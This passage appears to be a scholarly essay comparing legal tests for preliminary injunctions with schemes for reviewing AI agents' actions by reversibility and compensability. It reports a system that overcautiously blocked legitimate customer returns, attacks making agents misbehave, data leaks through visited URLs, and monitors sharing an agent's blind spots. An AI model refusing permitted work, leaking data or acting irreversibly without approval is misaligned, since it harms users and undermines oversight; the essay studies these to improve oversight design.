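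Lichtman concludes that judges should give more weight to the merits than to any estimate of harm, because they are trained to assess legal arguments. A judge who wants the fewest mistakes should follow the merits alone and grant the injunction whenever the plaintiff is more likely than not to win. If she also considers harm, she will make more mistakes, but they will be less serious if her estimates are any good. Lichtman compares four correct decisions and one terrible mistake with two correct decisions and three modest mistakes, and thinks reasonable people could disagree about which is better.

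### Irreparable benefits

Lichtman's main complaint is that judges count irreparable losses and ignore irreparable gains. His example is a patent on a chemical process that slows mutation in a type of animal cell. The patent holder hopes to develop a treatment for people, and a competitor has begun researching a similar process. The patent holder asks for an injunction to stop the research until trial.

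If the judge wrongly refuses an injunction, the patent holder loses ground to an infringer, which gains months of research it had no right to do. Some of that advantage will be impossible to take back. A competitor that expects to keep such gains has less reason to "invent around" the patent by finding a different process that does not infringe. If the judge wrongly grants the injunction, the competitor loses months of lawful research, and the patent holder gains protection it did not deserve. The prospect of that gain encourages owners of doubtful patents to sue.

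Lichtman therefore adds two terms to Posner's formula. The judge should grant the injunction if

P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

where Bd is the defendant's irreparable benefit from a wrongful refusal, and Bp is the plaintiff's from a wrongful grant. In the worked example without a bond, suppose Bd is $1 million and Bp is $250,000. The expected loss from refusing becomes 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million. The expected loss from granting becomes 0.4 × $2.25 million, or $0.9 million, so the judge should now grant the order.

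One objection is that this counts the same thing twice, and Lichtman addresses two versions of it separately. In one, each company's possible harm equals its own possible benefit, because both come from the same months of competition. He replies that the patent holder's harm is a reason to grant the injunction, while its undeserved benefit is a reason to refuse it. If harm and benefit were equal for each company, the formula would reduce to P > 1 − P, and the judge should simply follow the merits. Harm and benefit also may not be equally hard to undo, since a court can often take away the profits of unlawful sales more easily than it can work out which sales the other side lost.

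In the other version, one side's loss is the other side's gain, as in a dispute over $20. Double counting then doubles both sides of the inequality, so the result is the same as under Posner's original. Lichtman thinks the loss and gain are rarely exactly equal. For example, the months of research might be worth far more to a company with no other project than to one with several.

His reply does not cover the case in which only one of the losses is a transfer. Suppose the plaintiff's $1 million loss consists entirely of sales that pass to the defendant, while the defendant's $2 million loss would come from idle machinery and benefit nobody. Counting the transferred million twice raises the expected cost of refusing from $0.6 million to $1.2 million (0.6 × $2 million), which is more than the $0.8 million expected cost of granting, so the original result is reversed. Lichtman could say that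 two things have gone wrong, since one company has too little and the other too much. That is a good answer if the judge is trying to leave each party where the law would have put it, but a poor one if she is trying to minimise total loss, because the transferred sales are not a loss to the two companies combined.

Lichtman would not have courts consider irreparable benefits when deciding on a permanent injunction, because by then they treat the merits as settled and no longer allow for the chance of error.

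### Paying to keep a choice open

Economists have a different reason for avoiding irreversible acts, which applies even when there is no legal opponent. Keeping a choice open until more is known has value, which they call option value. In the classic article, as Sunstein describes it, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it.

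Suppose clearing a forest is worth $10 million. Preserving it is worth either $2 million or $16 million, with equal probability, and officials will learn which from a study in a year. Preserving it is worth $9 million on average, so clearing is the better choice if they must decide now. If they can wait, they can preserve the forest if it turns out to be worth $16 million and clear it otherwise. If a year's delay reduces the value of clearing by $1 million, waiting is worth half of $16 million plus half of $9 million, which is $12.5 million. They should wait unless the delay would cost more than $6 million. If they didn't expect to learn anything during the year, waiting would only postpone the same decision.

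Sunstein builds his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this reasoning. When officials face a loss they could not undo, and do not know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay something to keep their options open. A preliminary injunction is one way to do this, because it holds things as they are while the court learns more. Sunstein later connected the principle directly to irreparable harm. The buyer of an ordinary option normally pays for his own flexibility, but with an injunction the defendant bears any loss the bond does not cover. In discussing environmental policy, Sunstein warns that the cost of an option may fall on the people least able to afford it.

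He also cautions that there are often irreversible losses on all sides. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But money spent on new equipment cannot be recovered either, and replacing coal with nuclear power creates other long-lasting risks. In one group of environmental cases, an injunction against a logging road could have prevented crews from removing diseased trees, allowing the disease to spread through the forest.

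This caution limits the principle considerably. If only one choice is irreversible, that is a reason to accept some loss to avoid it. If both are, Sunstein thinks the decision-maker must assess the size and likelihood of each loss, which is close to what Leubsdorf wanted judges to do. Flexibility can also be a disadvantage. If a court leaves the law unsettled for three years, a company may refuse to build a factory during that time, and everyone might prefer an early decision that nobody could reopen.

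### Brooks's proposal to drop the harms

Brooks (2023) would keep option value and discard most of the other considerations. He objects to letting judges weigh harms and the public interest before trial when the law would forbid it afterwards. In *Comanche Nation v. United States* (2005), one tribe challenged federal approval of another's casino, and the merits depended on a treaty and regulations. The trial judge said only that the merits deserved more thought, but he granted an injunction because he considered the risk of crime and the first tribe's loss of authority more serious than the second tribe's lost income. Those considerations would probably have been irrelevant after trial.

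He also thinks multiplying the probability of winning by the size of the harm makes no sense. In his view, the law already reflects society's judgment about which harms to allow, so a judge who weighs those harms again counts them twice. He compares Posner's formula to diagnosing obesity by multiplying a man's waist measurement by his body mass index. Each number helps indicate obesity, but their product has no clear meaning.

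In place of harm, Brooks would measure how much of each order's effect becomes permanent before the court can reconsider. Suppose the choice is between remedy A and remedy B, and p is the probability that the court will finally choose A. The judge should choose A for now if

p × ΩB > (1 − p) × ΩA

where ΩA and ΩB are the shares of each remedy's effects that would become fixed before the final decision. If A turns out to be right, a temporary choice of B does damage only to the extent that nobody can reverse its effects.

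Brooks applies this to a prisoner who asks for a stay of execution because of a new constitutional argument. The judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she will accept the argument in a year, and she considers effects over ten years. A one-year stay makes permanent a tenth of the cost of imprisonment and of the risk of escape, but the court could still allow the execution later. Brooks estimates that 5 per cent of the stay's effects would become permanent, while an execution is 100 per cent permanent. Multiplying each share by the chance that the decision proves wrong gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for denying the stay and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for granting it, so the judge should grant the stay even though she expects to rule against the prisoner.

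Where both remedies become permanent at the same rate, the two shares cancel and the judge should follow the merits. Brooks's example is an Illinois dispute about Yogi, a 575-pound black bear that a man kept at home despite his neighbours' objections. Each month under a wrong order would either keep Yogi out of his old home or leave the neighbours in fear, but the court could still correct the order for the months that followed. The shares also cancel when everything becomes permanent at once, as with a request to protect a demonstration planned for next week.

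If the losses in the worked example build up evenly, Brooks would grant the injunction because 0.6 is greater than 0.4. Neither a bond nor the plaintiff's ability to recover $4 million would change that result. Brooks follows Grosskopf and Medina in holding that a later payment changes who bears a harm without undoing it, so his test depends on whether the harm can be reversed, regardless of compensation.

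Brooks's account explains clearly why a temporary decision should protect a later one, but it still requires value judgments. To reach 5 per cent for the stay, someone has to decide how much the execution matters compared with the cost of prison, and Brooks admits that his average is arbitrary. He replies that the judge need only decide which effects are weightier, not whether the death penalty is just.

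A more serious problem is that Brooks assumes every departure from the law is equally bad. Suppose a patient will die tomorrow without a single $20,000 dose of a drug, the manufacturer refuses to release it, and the judge gives the patient's claim a 45 per cent chance of succeeding. Neither decision can be undone after tomorrow, so under Brooks's test she would have to follow the merits and let the patient die. Under Posner's formula she would order the release, because the possible loss of a life far outweighs the possible loss of $20,000. Brooks could answer that a court would not order the dose after a full trial merely because the patient needed it. But before trial the judge does not know what the law requires, so she has to decide which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts already make this kind of judgment when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because they regard convicting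 an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one.

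## How reviewers of AI agents' actions use the idea of compensation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, programs that let it do things like edit files, send messages and book flights. In plan review, the agent proposes an action, and a person or another system approves or refuses it before the tool runs. The reviewer is much like a judge before trial. She has to decide quickly, without knowing everything that will follow, and refusing has a downside, because the work stops. Under several recent proposals, an agent could act alone if somebody could undo the action afterwards, and would otherwise need approval.

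People cannot usefully review every step an agent takes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests for approval lead people to approve out of habit. They want reviewers to focus on actions that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain, or likely to affect people other than the user. The review also has to happen before a payment or message goes out.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how people monitor an agent's actions, but only six clearly described when somebody could intervene. Two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and one clearly described how an affected person could challenge it. Companies may have controls they do not publish, so these figures reflect only what outsiders can learn.

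### Sagas

The idea of a compensating action comes from databases. A database normally applies either all of a transaction's changes or none of them. To guarantee this, it usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends. That causes little trouble when a transaction takes a fraction of a second, but when one takes hours, other users have to wait.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into a series of short transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which releases its records when it finishes. They called such a job a saga. For each step that the system might have to undo, a programmer writes a compensating transaction, C1 for T1 and so on. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

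- T1, T2, …, Tn, if everything succeeds
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, if the job stops after step j

If a customer wants seats on five flights and the fourth booking fails, the system cancels the third, then the second, then the first.

A compensating transaction cancels a booking by subtracting one from the current count. Suppose a flight had 80 bookings before the saga added one, and another customer then booked too, making 82. Subtracting one leaves 81, whereas restoring the old figure of 80 would erase the other customer's booking. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe this as undoing the step "from a semantic point of view", without necessarily returning the database to its earlier state.

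Compensation also preserves other people's work. In ordinary recovery, undoing one transaction can mean undoing every later transaction that relied on it, a problem known as cascading aborts. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* presents compensation as a way to avoid this. The drawback is that anyone who has already acted on the mistaken result is left with the consequences.

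Garcia-Molina and Salem thought programmers could compensate even for some actions outside the database. After printing a cheque, the system could send the bank a stop-payment order, and after sending a letter, it could send another explaining the problem. They accepted that firing a missile might have no compensating transaction. Their letter example is doubtful, because the second letter corrects the record but the recipient has still read the first. If a hospital wrongly tells a patient that she has cancer and corrects itself a week later, she has still spent a week believing she had cancer.

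Researchers who study AI agents now use a similar three-way classification. An action is restorable if somebody can return everything to its exact earlier state, as when an agent moves a file and can move it back. It is compensable if a later step can offset it but leaves some difference, such as a cancellation fee. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

### Compensating actions and damages

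A compensating action differs from compensation in court in several ways:

| | Compensating action | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it is enough | The designer of the system, or the user the agent works for | A judge or jury, after hearing both sides |
| When they decide | Often before anything has gone wrong | After the harm |
| What it consists of | Any offsetting step, such as a cancellation or correction, with or without a payment | Money |
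| What it aims at | A state that the operator or user can accept | Making good the victim's loss |
| Whether outsiders' losses count | Only if the designer thought of them | Only if the outsider has a legal claim |

Suppose an agent that manages a clinic's calendar cancels the wrong patient's appointment. Its compensating action books the patient into the next free slot, three weeks later. The calendar is in order again, so the clinic may consider the mistake compensated, but her illness may have worsened in the meantime. If she sued, a court would ask what the delay had done to her, and courts have treated delayed treatment as irreparable harm.

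The two classifications can also differ in the opposite direction. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives a settled financial transaction as an example of an irreversible action. If an agent pays $5,000 to the wrong company and the bank will not recall the money, the agent cannot undo the payment. But if the company is solvent and legally has to return the money, a court would regard the loss as easy to repair. "Irreversible" in these schemes usually means that no practical step would undo or offset the action, even if a court could later order repayment. A reviewer who equated it with "irreparable" would be too strict about the payment and too lenient about the appointment.

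### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published a more detailed scheme in November 2026. They call it Reversibility Classes, and it has five levels:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state is recoverable, and no outsider has observed the change | Act, then notify |
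| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects also belong here | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

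A person can still authorise an R4 action. An action with several effects takes the highest class among them. The software treats an unfamiliar tool as R4 unless it has trusted information about what the tool does.

A database example shows the difference between R1 and R2. An agent creates a table that numbers its rows automatically, then deletes the table. The user's data is as it was before, but the database keeps an empty internal table that it made for the numbering. Most users would accept this harmless leftover, but the database has not returned exactly to its earlier state.

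Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal, meaning the party whose authority and means of recovery are under assessment, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

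A log of deleted records is therefore not enough if the agent lacks permission to put them back.

The condition about outsiders leads to the scheme's strictest rule. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message, because its readers may remember it. An organisation can lower the class of other actions by recording a good reason, such as a confirmed backup, but not the class of a disclosure. This is stricter than Judge Heytens's view in the Social Security case that a later order to destroy the data might be enough.

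The rule has a gap, because Waghmare and Sufi classify a change that incidentally notifies people by whether the change itself is recoverable. Suppose an agent renames a meeting "Ending the contract", and the calendar automatically emails the new title to the client. The agent can easily restore the old title, but the client has already read the new one. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between deliberate disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

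#### How many actions are compensable

They applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57 per cent were irreversible and only 9 per cent were compensable.

These figures do not measure how often agents take irreversible actions, because they count each tool once, however often agents use it. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. They normally reflect the broadest effect a tool can have, so a database tool that can delete everything may get a high class even if most people use it to look up addresses.

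Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, approving most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Two tools stayed unrated for lack of evidence. The other 148 ratings compare with the draft labels as follows:

| Draft label | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
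| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The review agreed with about half of the draft labels overall, including 58 of the 68 in the two extreme classes but only 17 of the 80 in the classes between them. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable in the draft, the review kept one in that class and moved 15 to compensable. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might observe a change and who could reverse it.

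This is weak evidence about which labels are right, because the reviewer was a coauthor who had seen the AI system's suggestions, some of which were mistaken. For example, the system classed a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool has an option to write its results to a file. But the review does suggest that the middle classes, the ones that depend on judging whether a repair is good enough, are hard to apply consistently.

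#### Restoring one person's work and destroying another's

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery methods work when somebody has changed things since the agent acted. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and a later edit changed a different paragraph. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit in all four test files. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

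The problem with restoring the old number of airline bookings also arose in a database. After the agent created a table, another user added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact state before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the new row. A test that checked only whether the earlier state had returned would have counted this as a success. Exact restoration is therefore not always better than a compensating action.

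#### Would the scheme prevent harm?

Waghmare and Sufi tested the scheme on recordings of 2,158 agent runs, some of which included attacks that tried to make the agent misbehave. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and their software would have required approval for that action in all 29. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes data, would have required it in 18 of them. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the software would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

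All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure. This is reasonable, because an agent that has read private data can leak it through the address of a page it requests. When the software treated web visits as ordinary reading, it caught only 18 cases. Waghmare and Sufi did not measure whether the software reduced harm, and the recordings cannot show what would have happened after a pause, since a hurried reviewer might have approved the harmful action.

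### The cost of changing a plan

Zhai and colleagues use a similar classification to study users who change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose an agent has booked an indoor dinner and sent the invitations when the user decides she wants an outdoor barbecue. Their "Irreversibility Cost Principle" gives the cost of dealing with each completed action that conflicts with the new instruction:

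- If the action had no effect on the world, there is nothing to undo, so the cost is zero.
- If it is exactly reversible, the cost is that of reversing it, which is usually small.
- If it is compensable, the agent must pay a positive cost to offset it, whatever method it uses.
- If it is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instruction.

The principle is true by definition, because Zhai and colleagues define a compensable action as one with no exact inverse and assume that offsetting it always has a cost. A reviewer therefore cannot use their proof to decide which class a real action belongs to. Zhai and colleagues consider a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi would put an email to an outsider in R4. A correction sent the same day is probably enough if the email gave the wrong time for a dinner, but it would achieve nothing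 if the email revealed a colleague's salary.

Once an agent has acted, better planning cannot reduce the loss that is by then unavoidable, but a better order of steps could have prevented it. For example, the agent could settle the venue and menu before sending any invitations. The makers of its tools could also provide more ways to undo actions.

Zhai and colleagues also propose measuring how adaptable a task is by the share of its available tools that either have no effect or are exactly reversible. They claim that if this share is 75 per cent, at least a quarter of the agent's actions will on average carry unavoidable costs. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent might read 19 files and send one email, even if a quarter of its tools send emails.

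Researchers tested a method for handling a new instruction that conflicts with actions an agent has already taken. The agent goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action that is compensable or irreversible, compensates for what followed, and continues under the new instruction. In 1,008 runs comparing five approaches, the method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and starting again from scratch scored 3.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again.

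The experiment is good evidence that agents don't have to throw away all their work when a user changes her mind. It provides little evidence about harm, because the tools were simulated and a language model graded the results. It counted the agent's compensating steps but did not measure the harm the original actions had done to other people, such as a guest who had already bought a train ticket.

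### Finding a way back before approval

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, want a program to work out how to recover from an action before allowing it. For each tool, a human expert first records which other tool could undo or offset it, how confident the expert is in that, and what would be lost. When the agent proposes an action, the program searches these records for a recovery sequence and checks any conditions against the current data. It scores each step of the sequence from 0 to 1:

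- For an exact reversal, or one whose conditions are met, the score is the expert's confidence, w.
- For a compensating step, the score is w × (1 − L), where L is the share of value that the expert considers lost.
- If the proposed action uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program refuses the action if the score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to change a flight, and the expert is 95 per cent confident that a later change could offset it. Whatever the passenger thinks of the loss, the program allows the change if the loss is 10 per cent, because the score is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, but refuses it if the loss is 20 per cent, because the score is 0.76.

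A reviewer can see from the recovery sequence why the program classified an action as recoverable. But Kang and colleagues did not test the sequences by carrying them out, so one that looks plausible could still fail.

They tested the program on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six language models. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four of the models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest did worse. For the shop, one strong model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

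The losses in the shop probably came from refusing legitimate requests. The program often blocked returns and exchanges because it classed them as having effects outside the system. But a customer who asks to return a lamp wants the return to happen, so being unable to undo it is hardly a reason for the agent to refuse. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks for the customer's consent, but they had no reliable results for it.

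Even the gains for the airline may have little to do with recovery. In one test, the researchers allowed only exact reversals, and since the airline's tools had none, the program refused almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087 points, about the same as the 0.080 gain with the full method in that set of tests. Weaker models may have done better because the program stopped them from acting. The scores measured whether the agent completed its tasks correctly, so they do not show how much harm the program prevented.

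### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers also give their models general instructions about actions that are hard to undo. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh, among other things, how severe and how reversible a harm would be. When Claude works on long tasks without close supervision, Anthropic wants it to avoid unnecessary delays, for example by making choices that people can easily see and reverse. But it asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because waiting for a person to confirm is most likely to be worthwhile at that point.

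OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the spec, models should keep side effects within what the user has approved, be open about those effects, and favour approaches that are easy to reverse. For instance, a model tidying a folder could move old files to an archive instead of deleting them.

Both companies rely mainly on the model's judgment, without a fixed list of classes like R0 to R4. This lets a model treat the email about the dinner differently from the one about the salary, even though it would send both with the same tool. But the model proposing an action also makes the first judgment about whether anyone could undo it, so a separate reviewer is useful when that judgment is wrong.

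## Whether a compensation test suits the approval of AI plans

Under a compensation test, a reviewer would sort an AI agent's proposed actions by whether money could make up for the harm they might do. The agent could go ahead alone if it could, and would need approval if it could not. The argument for the test has three premises:

1. Reviewers can examine only a small share of what agents propose.
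2. If money can repair a harm, somebody can put it right later, so preventing it gains little.
3. If money cannot repair a harm, the only protection is to prevent it.

Reviewers should therefore concentrate on actions that threaten harms money cannot repair.

The first premise is the safest. Waghmare and Sufi found about 1.57 requests per ordinary run in their recordings. At that rate, a company with 5,000 runs a day would face about 7,900 requests daily, or 66 hours of work at 30 seconds each, so it would need some way to decide which requests deserve proper attention.

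The third premise is nearly true by definition, but an agent can sometimes restore something that money could not replace. If it moves a family's only wedding video to the wrong folder, no payment could replace the video, but none is needed because the agent can move it back. A reviewer should therefore check whether the agent can restore what was lost before she considers whether money could compensate for it.

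Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise. A harm that money could repair may stay unrepaired because nobody has to pay, or because the victim never finds out. Even when somebody does pay, the payment is a loss to them.

Suppose an agent wants to order $2 million of stock, with a 5 per cent chance that the order is a mistake costing $800,000. The company can afford the loss, but a ten-minute check that would catch the mistake is worth $40,000 on average. A judge can let the defendant decide whether to run such a risk, but a reviewer usually works for the company that would pay, and so has reason to want the check.

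A defender of the test can answer that ordinary spending limits already deal with a company's own losses, and that the test is for harm to other people. This is a good answer, but it means the test can only be one part of a review. Similarly, Waghmare and Sufi do not offer their own scheme as a substitute for judging how severe a harm is. People may suffer badly before any compensation arrives.

### Who would have to pay

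An agent owns nothing, so anyone it harms has to sue a person or company. This is often the operator, the business that put the agent to work. Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Victims may also sue the developer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, wants more than $110 million from Google because an AI-written search summary described a nonexistent lawsuit against it. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading the summary, and that this cost it $25 million in sales in 2024.

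A company that causes a loss does not always owe damages for it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article, explains that current US law requires a victim to prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. An agent might wipe another firm's server even though its operator and developer both took reasonable care. In that case, perhaps nobody would have to compensate the firm, although its loss has a clear price.

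The law professor Gabriel Weil would make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares them with people who use dynamite or keep a tiger, who are already strictly liable for injuries. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a version of strict liability for AI catastrophes based on the rules for nuclear power. Only the developer would be liable, up to a fixed cap. A reviewer would then know whom the victims could sue, but the victims would bear any loss above the cap. The paper responds that a company's solvency limits what it can pay in any case.

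#### Operators with little to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how that limit affects behaviour. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as he would treat one of $30,000, because he can lose no more than he has. If he is indifferent to risk as such, he chooses the amount of care x that minimises

x + p(x) × y

where p(x) is the probability of an accident and y is his assets. The best amount of care for everyone minimises x + p(x) × h, where h is the whole harm. When y is smaller than h, he takes too little care.

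Suppose an operator with assets of $400,000 runs an agent that has a 2 per cent chance of doing $1 million of damage. Hiring a reviewer for $5,000 would halve that chance and prevent $10,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society as a whole. But under strict liability the operator can lose no more than its $400,000. The reviewer would therefore save it only $4,000 on average, so it doesn't hire her.

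Shavell found that negligence rules suffer less from this problem. If hiring the reviewer counts as reasonable care, the operator avoids liability by hiring her. It will do so, because spending $5,000 saves it an expected payment of $8,000. But if an accident happens anyway, the victim gets nothing. Under strict liability, the victim would be entitled to damages, though the operator could pay only part of them.

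The problem is likely to be common among new AI businesses. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes it in AI legal services, which early-stage companies with limited funds often provide. A wrong answer about a filing deadline could cost 1,000 clients a $20,000 claim each, for a total loss of $20 million, which is more than most start-ups have.

#### Insurance and its exclusions

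Liability insurance can support a compensation test only if operators buy it, and Shavell showed why those who most need it may not. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. Insurance also makes people more careful only if the insurer can observe their precautions and adjust the premium. Insurers can do some of this for AI, and according to the Hindustan Times article *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, they often run simulations to test how likely a system is to make mistakes before they agree to cover it.

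The available insurance cover is still small. The reinsurer Munich Re sells up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models, while insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those estimates may be high, because these insurers sell AI cover.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. Another removes only cover for personal and advertising injury, and the third concerns injuries and damage from products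 and completed work. AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately.

It is not clear how much cover businesses have lost. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many traditional policies still pay for losses involving AI. For instance, a cyber policy might cover a logistics failure, and an employment policy might cover discrimination by a hiring tool. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend other insurers to its clients. Jergler reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. Lucas's *Why your clients probably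 aren’t covered for AI* (2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most affected businesses had not checked.

Insurance may therefore cover an agent's action in December but not the same action by that agent in January. A reviewer can check this by reading the policy rather than assuming that the insurance will pay. A gap in coverage matters less for large, solvent operators, because they can pay most claims themselves.

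#### Harm beyond anyone's means

Some possible harms would exceed anyone's ability to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether a liability of about $20 billion would leave leading AI companies judgment-proof. Insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that sum, but the paper treats threats to human existence as plainly uninsurable. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes whose victims nobody could feasibly compensate.

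A compensation test works for a proposed action that plainly risks a catastrophe no payment could compensate for, because a person would have to review the action. It works badly when the danger is a tiny chance of catastrophe attached to each of thousands of routine actions. Weil proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose a $10 million accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $500 billion one. Adding the expected loss from the catastrophe would raise the award by $500 million, which developers would have to take into account beforehand.

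*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages may be unconstitutional, that suitable near misses may be hard to identify, and that the awards would tell developers little about which precautions to take. It prefers a government insurer that charges risk-based premiums, but accepts that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that his remedy fails if no smaller accidents come before a catastrophe. He also expects liability to have little influence on governments that use AI, because the law often shields them and officials care more about politics than damages.

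### Victims who never make a claim

People can collect damages only if they know they have a claim. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator may have a complete record of what its agent did, while the person affected receives no notice and has no reference number to quote. A traveller whose booking was cancelled by somebody else's agent will find out at the airport, but a job applicant whose form an agent has misfiled may conclude that the employer preferred someone else.

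Small losses often go unclaimed even when people notice them. Suppose an agent adds a mistaken $3 delivery charge to 200,000 orders, so customers lose $600,000 in total. The shop could easily repair each loss with a $3 refund. But if one in ten customers notices the charge and one in five of those asks for a refund, the shop repays $12,000 and keeps the other $588,000.

The shop could repay everyone without waiting for claims, because it knows who paid the charge and how to reach them. Automatic repayment is the best answer to the objection, and a reviewer could make it a condition of approval. It does not help when the operator does not know who the losers are. Weil gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections, harms that would be unlikely to give anybody a legal claim. A voter who stayed at home because of a false report about her polling station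 has lost the chance to vote, but she could hardly prove who caused the loss or what it was worth.

Hayenhjelm thinks that carelessly exposing people to a risk can wrong all of them, including those who come to no harm. Damages compensate only the people who were hurt. She also worries that people who suffer the same wrong repeatedly may come to doubt their own worth and accept less and less compensation. An operator that used past settlements to price future harm would then conclude that harming these people costs less than it used to. Railton's complaint that compensation becomes a price for pursuing one's own ends applies especially strongly here.

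### Forecasting a repair

The reviewer has to decide, before a harm happens, whether money could compensate for it. Judges also do this when they rule before trial, but they have heard from both sides. An operator with thousands of requests would probably let another AI system sort them first.

Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 50 risk harm that money cannot repair. The sorting system catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. People then examine about 543 actions instead of 10,000, and 5 dangerous ones go through unexamined. Examining 543 actions chosen at random would, on average, find fewer than 3 of the 50. An imperfect forecast can therefore still be very useful, which is a strong argument for the test.

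The figures assume that the sorting system's mistakes are independent of the agent's. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checker can share an agent's blind spots if it uses the same model or the same information. A human checker may also see only the agent's summary. Of the 63 papers and documents they examined, only four clearly showed that the checker was independent. If an agent mistakes a customer's photographs for duplicates and asks to delete them, a checker that relies on the agent's description will make the same mistake.

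Engineers can at least test whether restoration works. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally labelled one tool as restorable. It saves a new version of a project in Git, a program that tracks changes to files. They then tried the documented way of undoing a save during an unfinished merge of two versions, and it did not restore everything they were checking. Nobody can test compensation beforehand in this way, because the result depends on how the victims live with the loss and on whether the operator still has money when they ask for it.

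Approving an early step can also make later ones harder to refuse, as Breyer argued about government projects in *Sierra Club v. Marsh*. If an AI agent has already paid a deposit on new offices and told the staff about the move, a manager is less likely to refuse the lease, even though she could get the deposit back and correct the announcement.

### Many small acts

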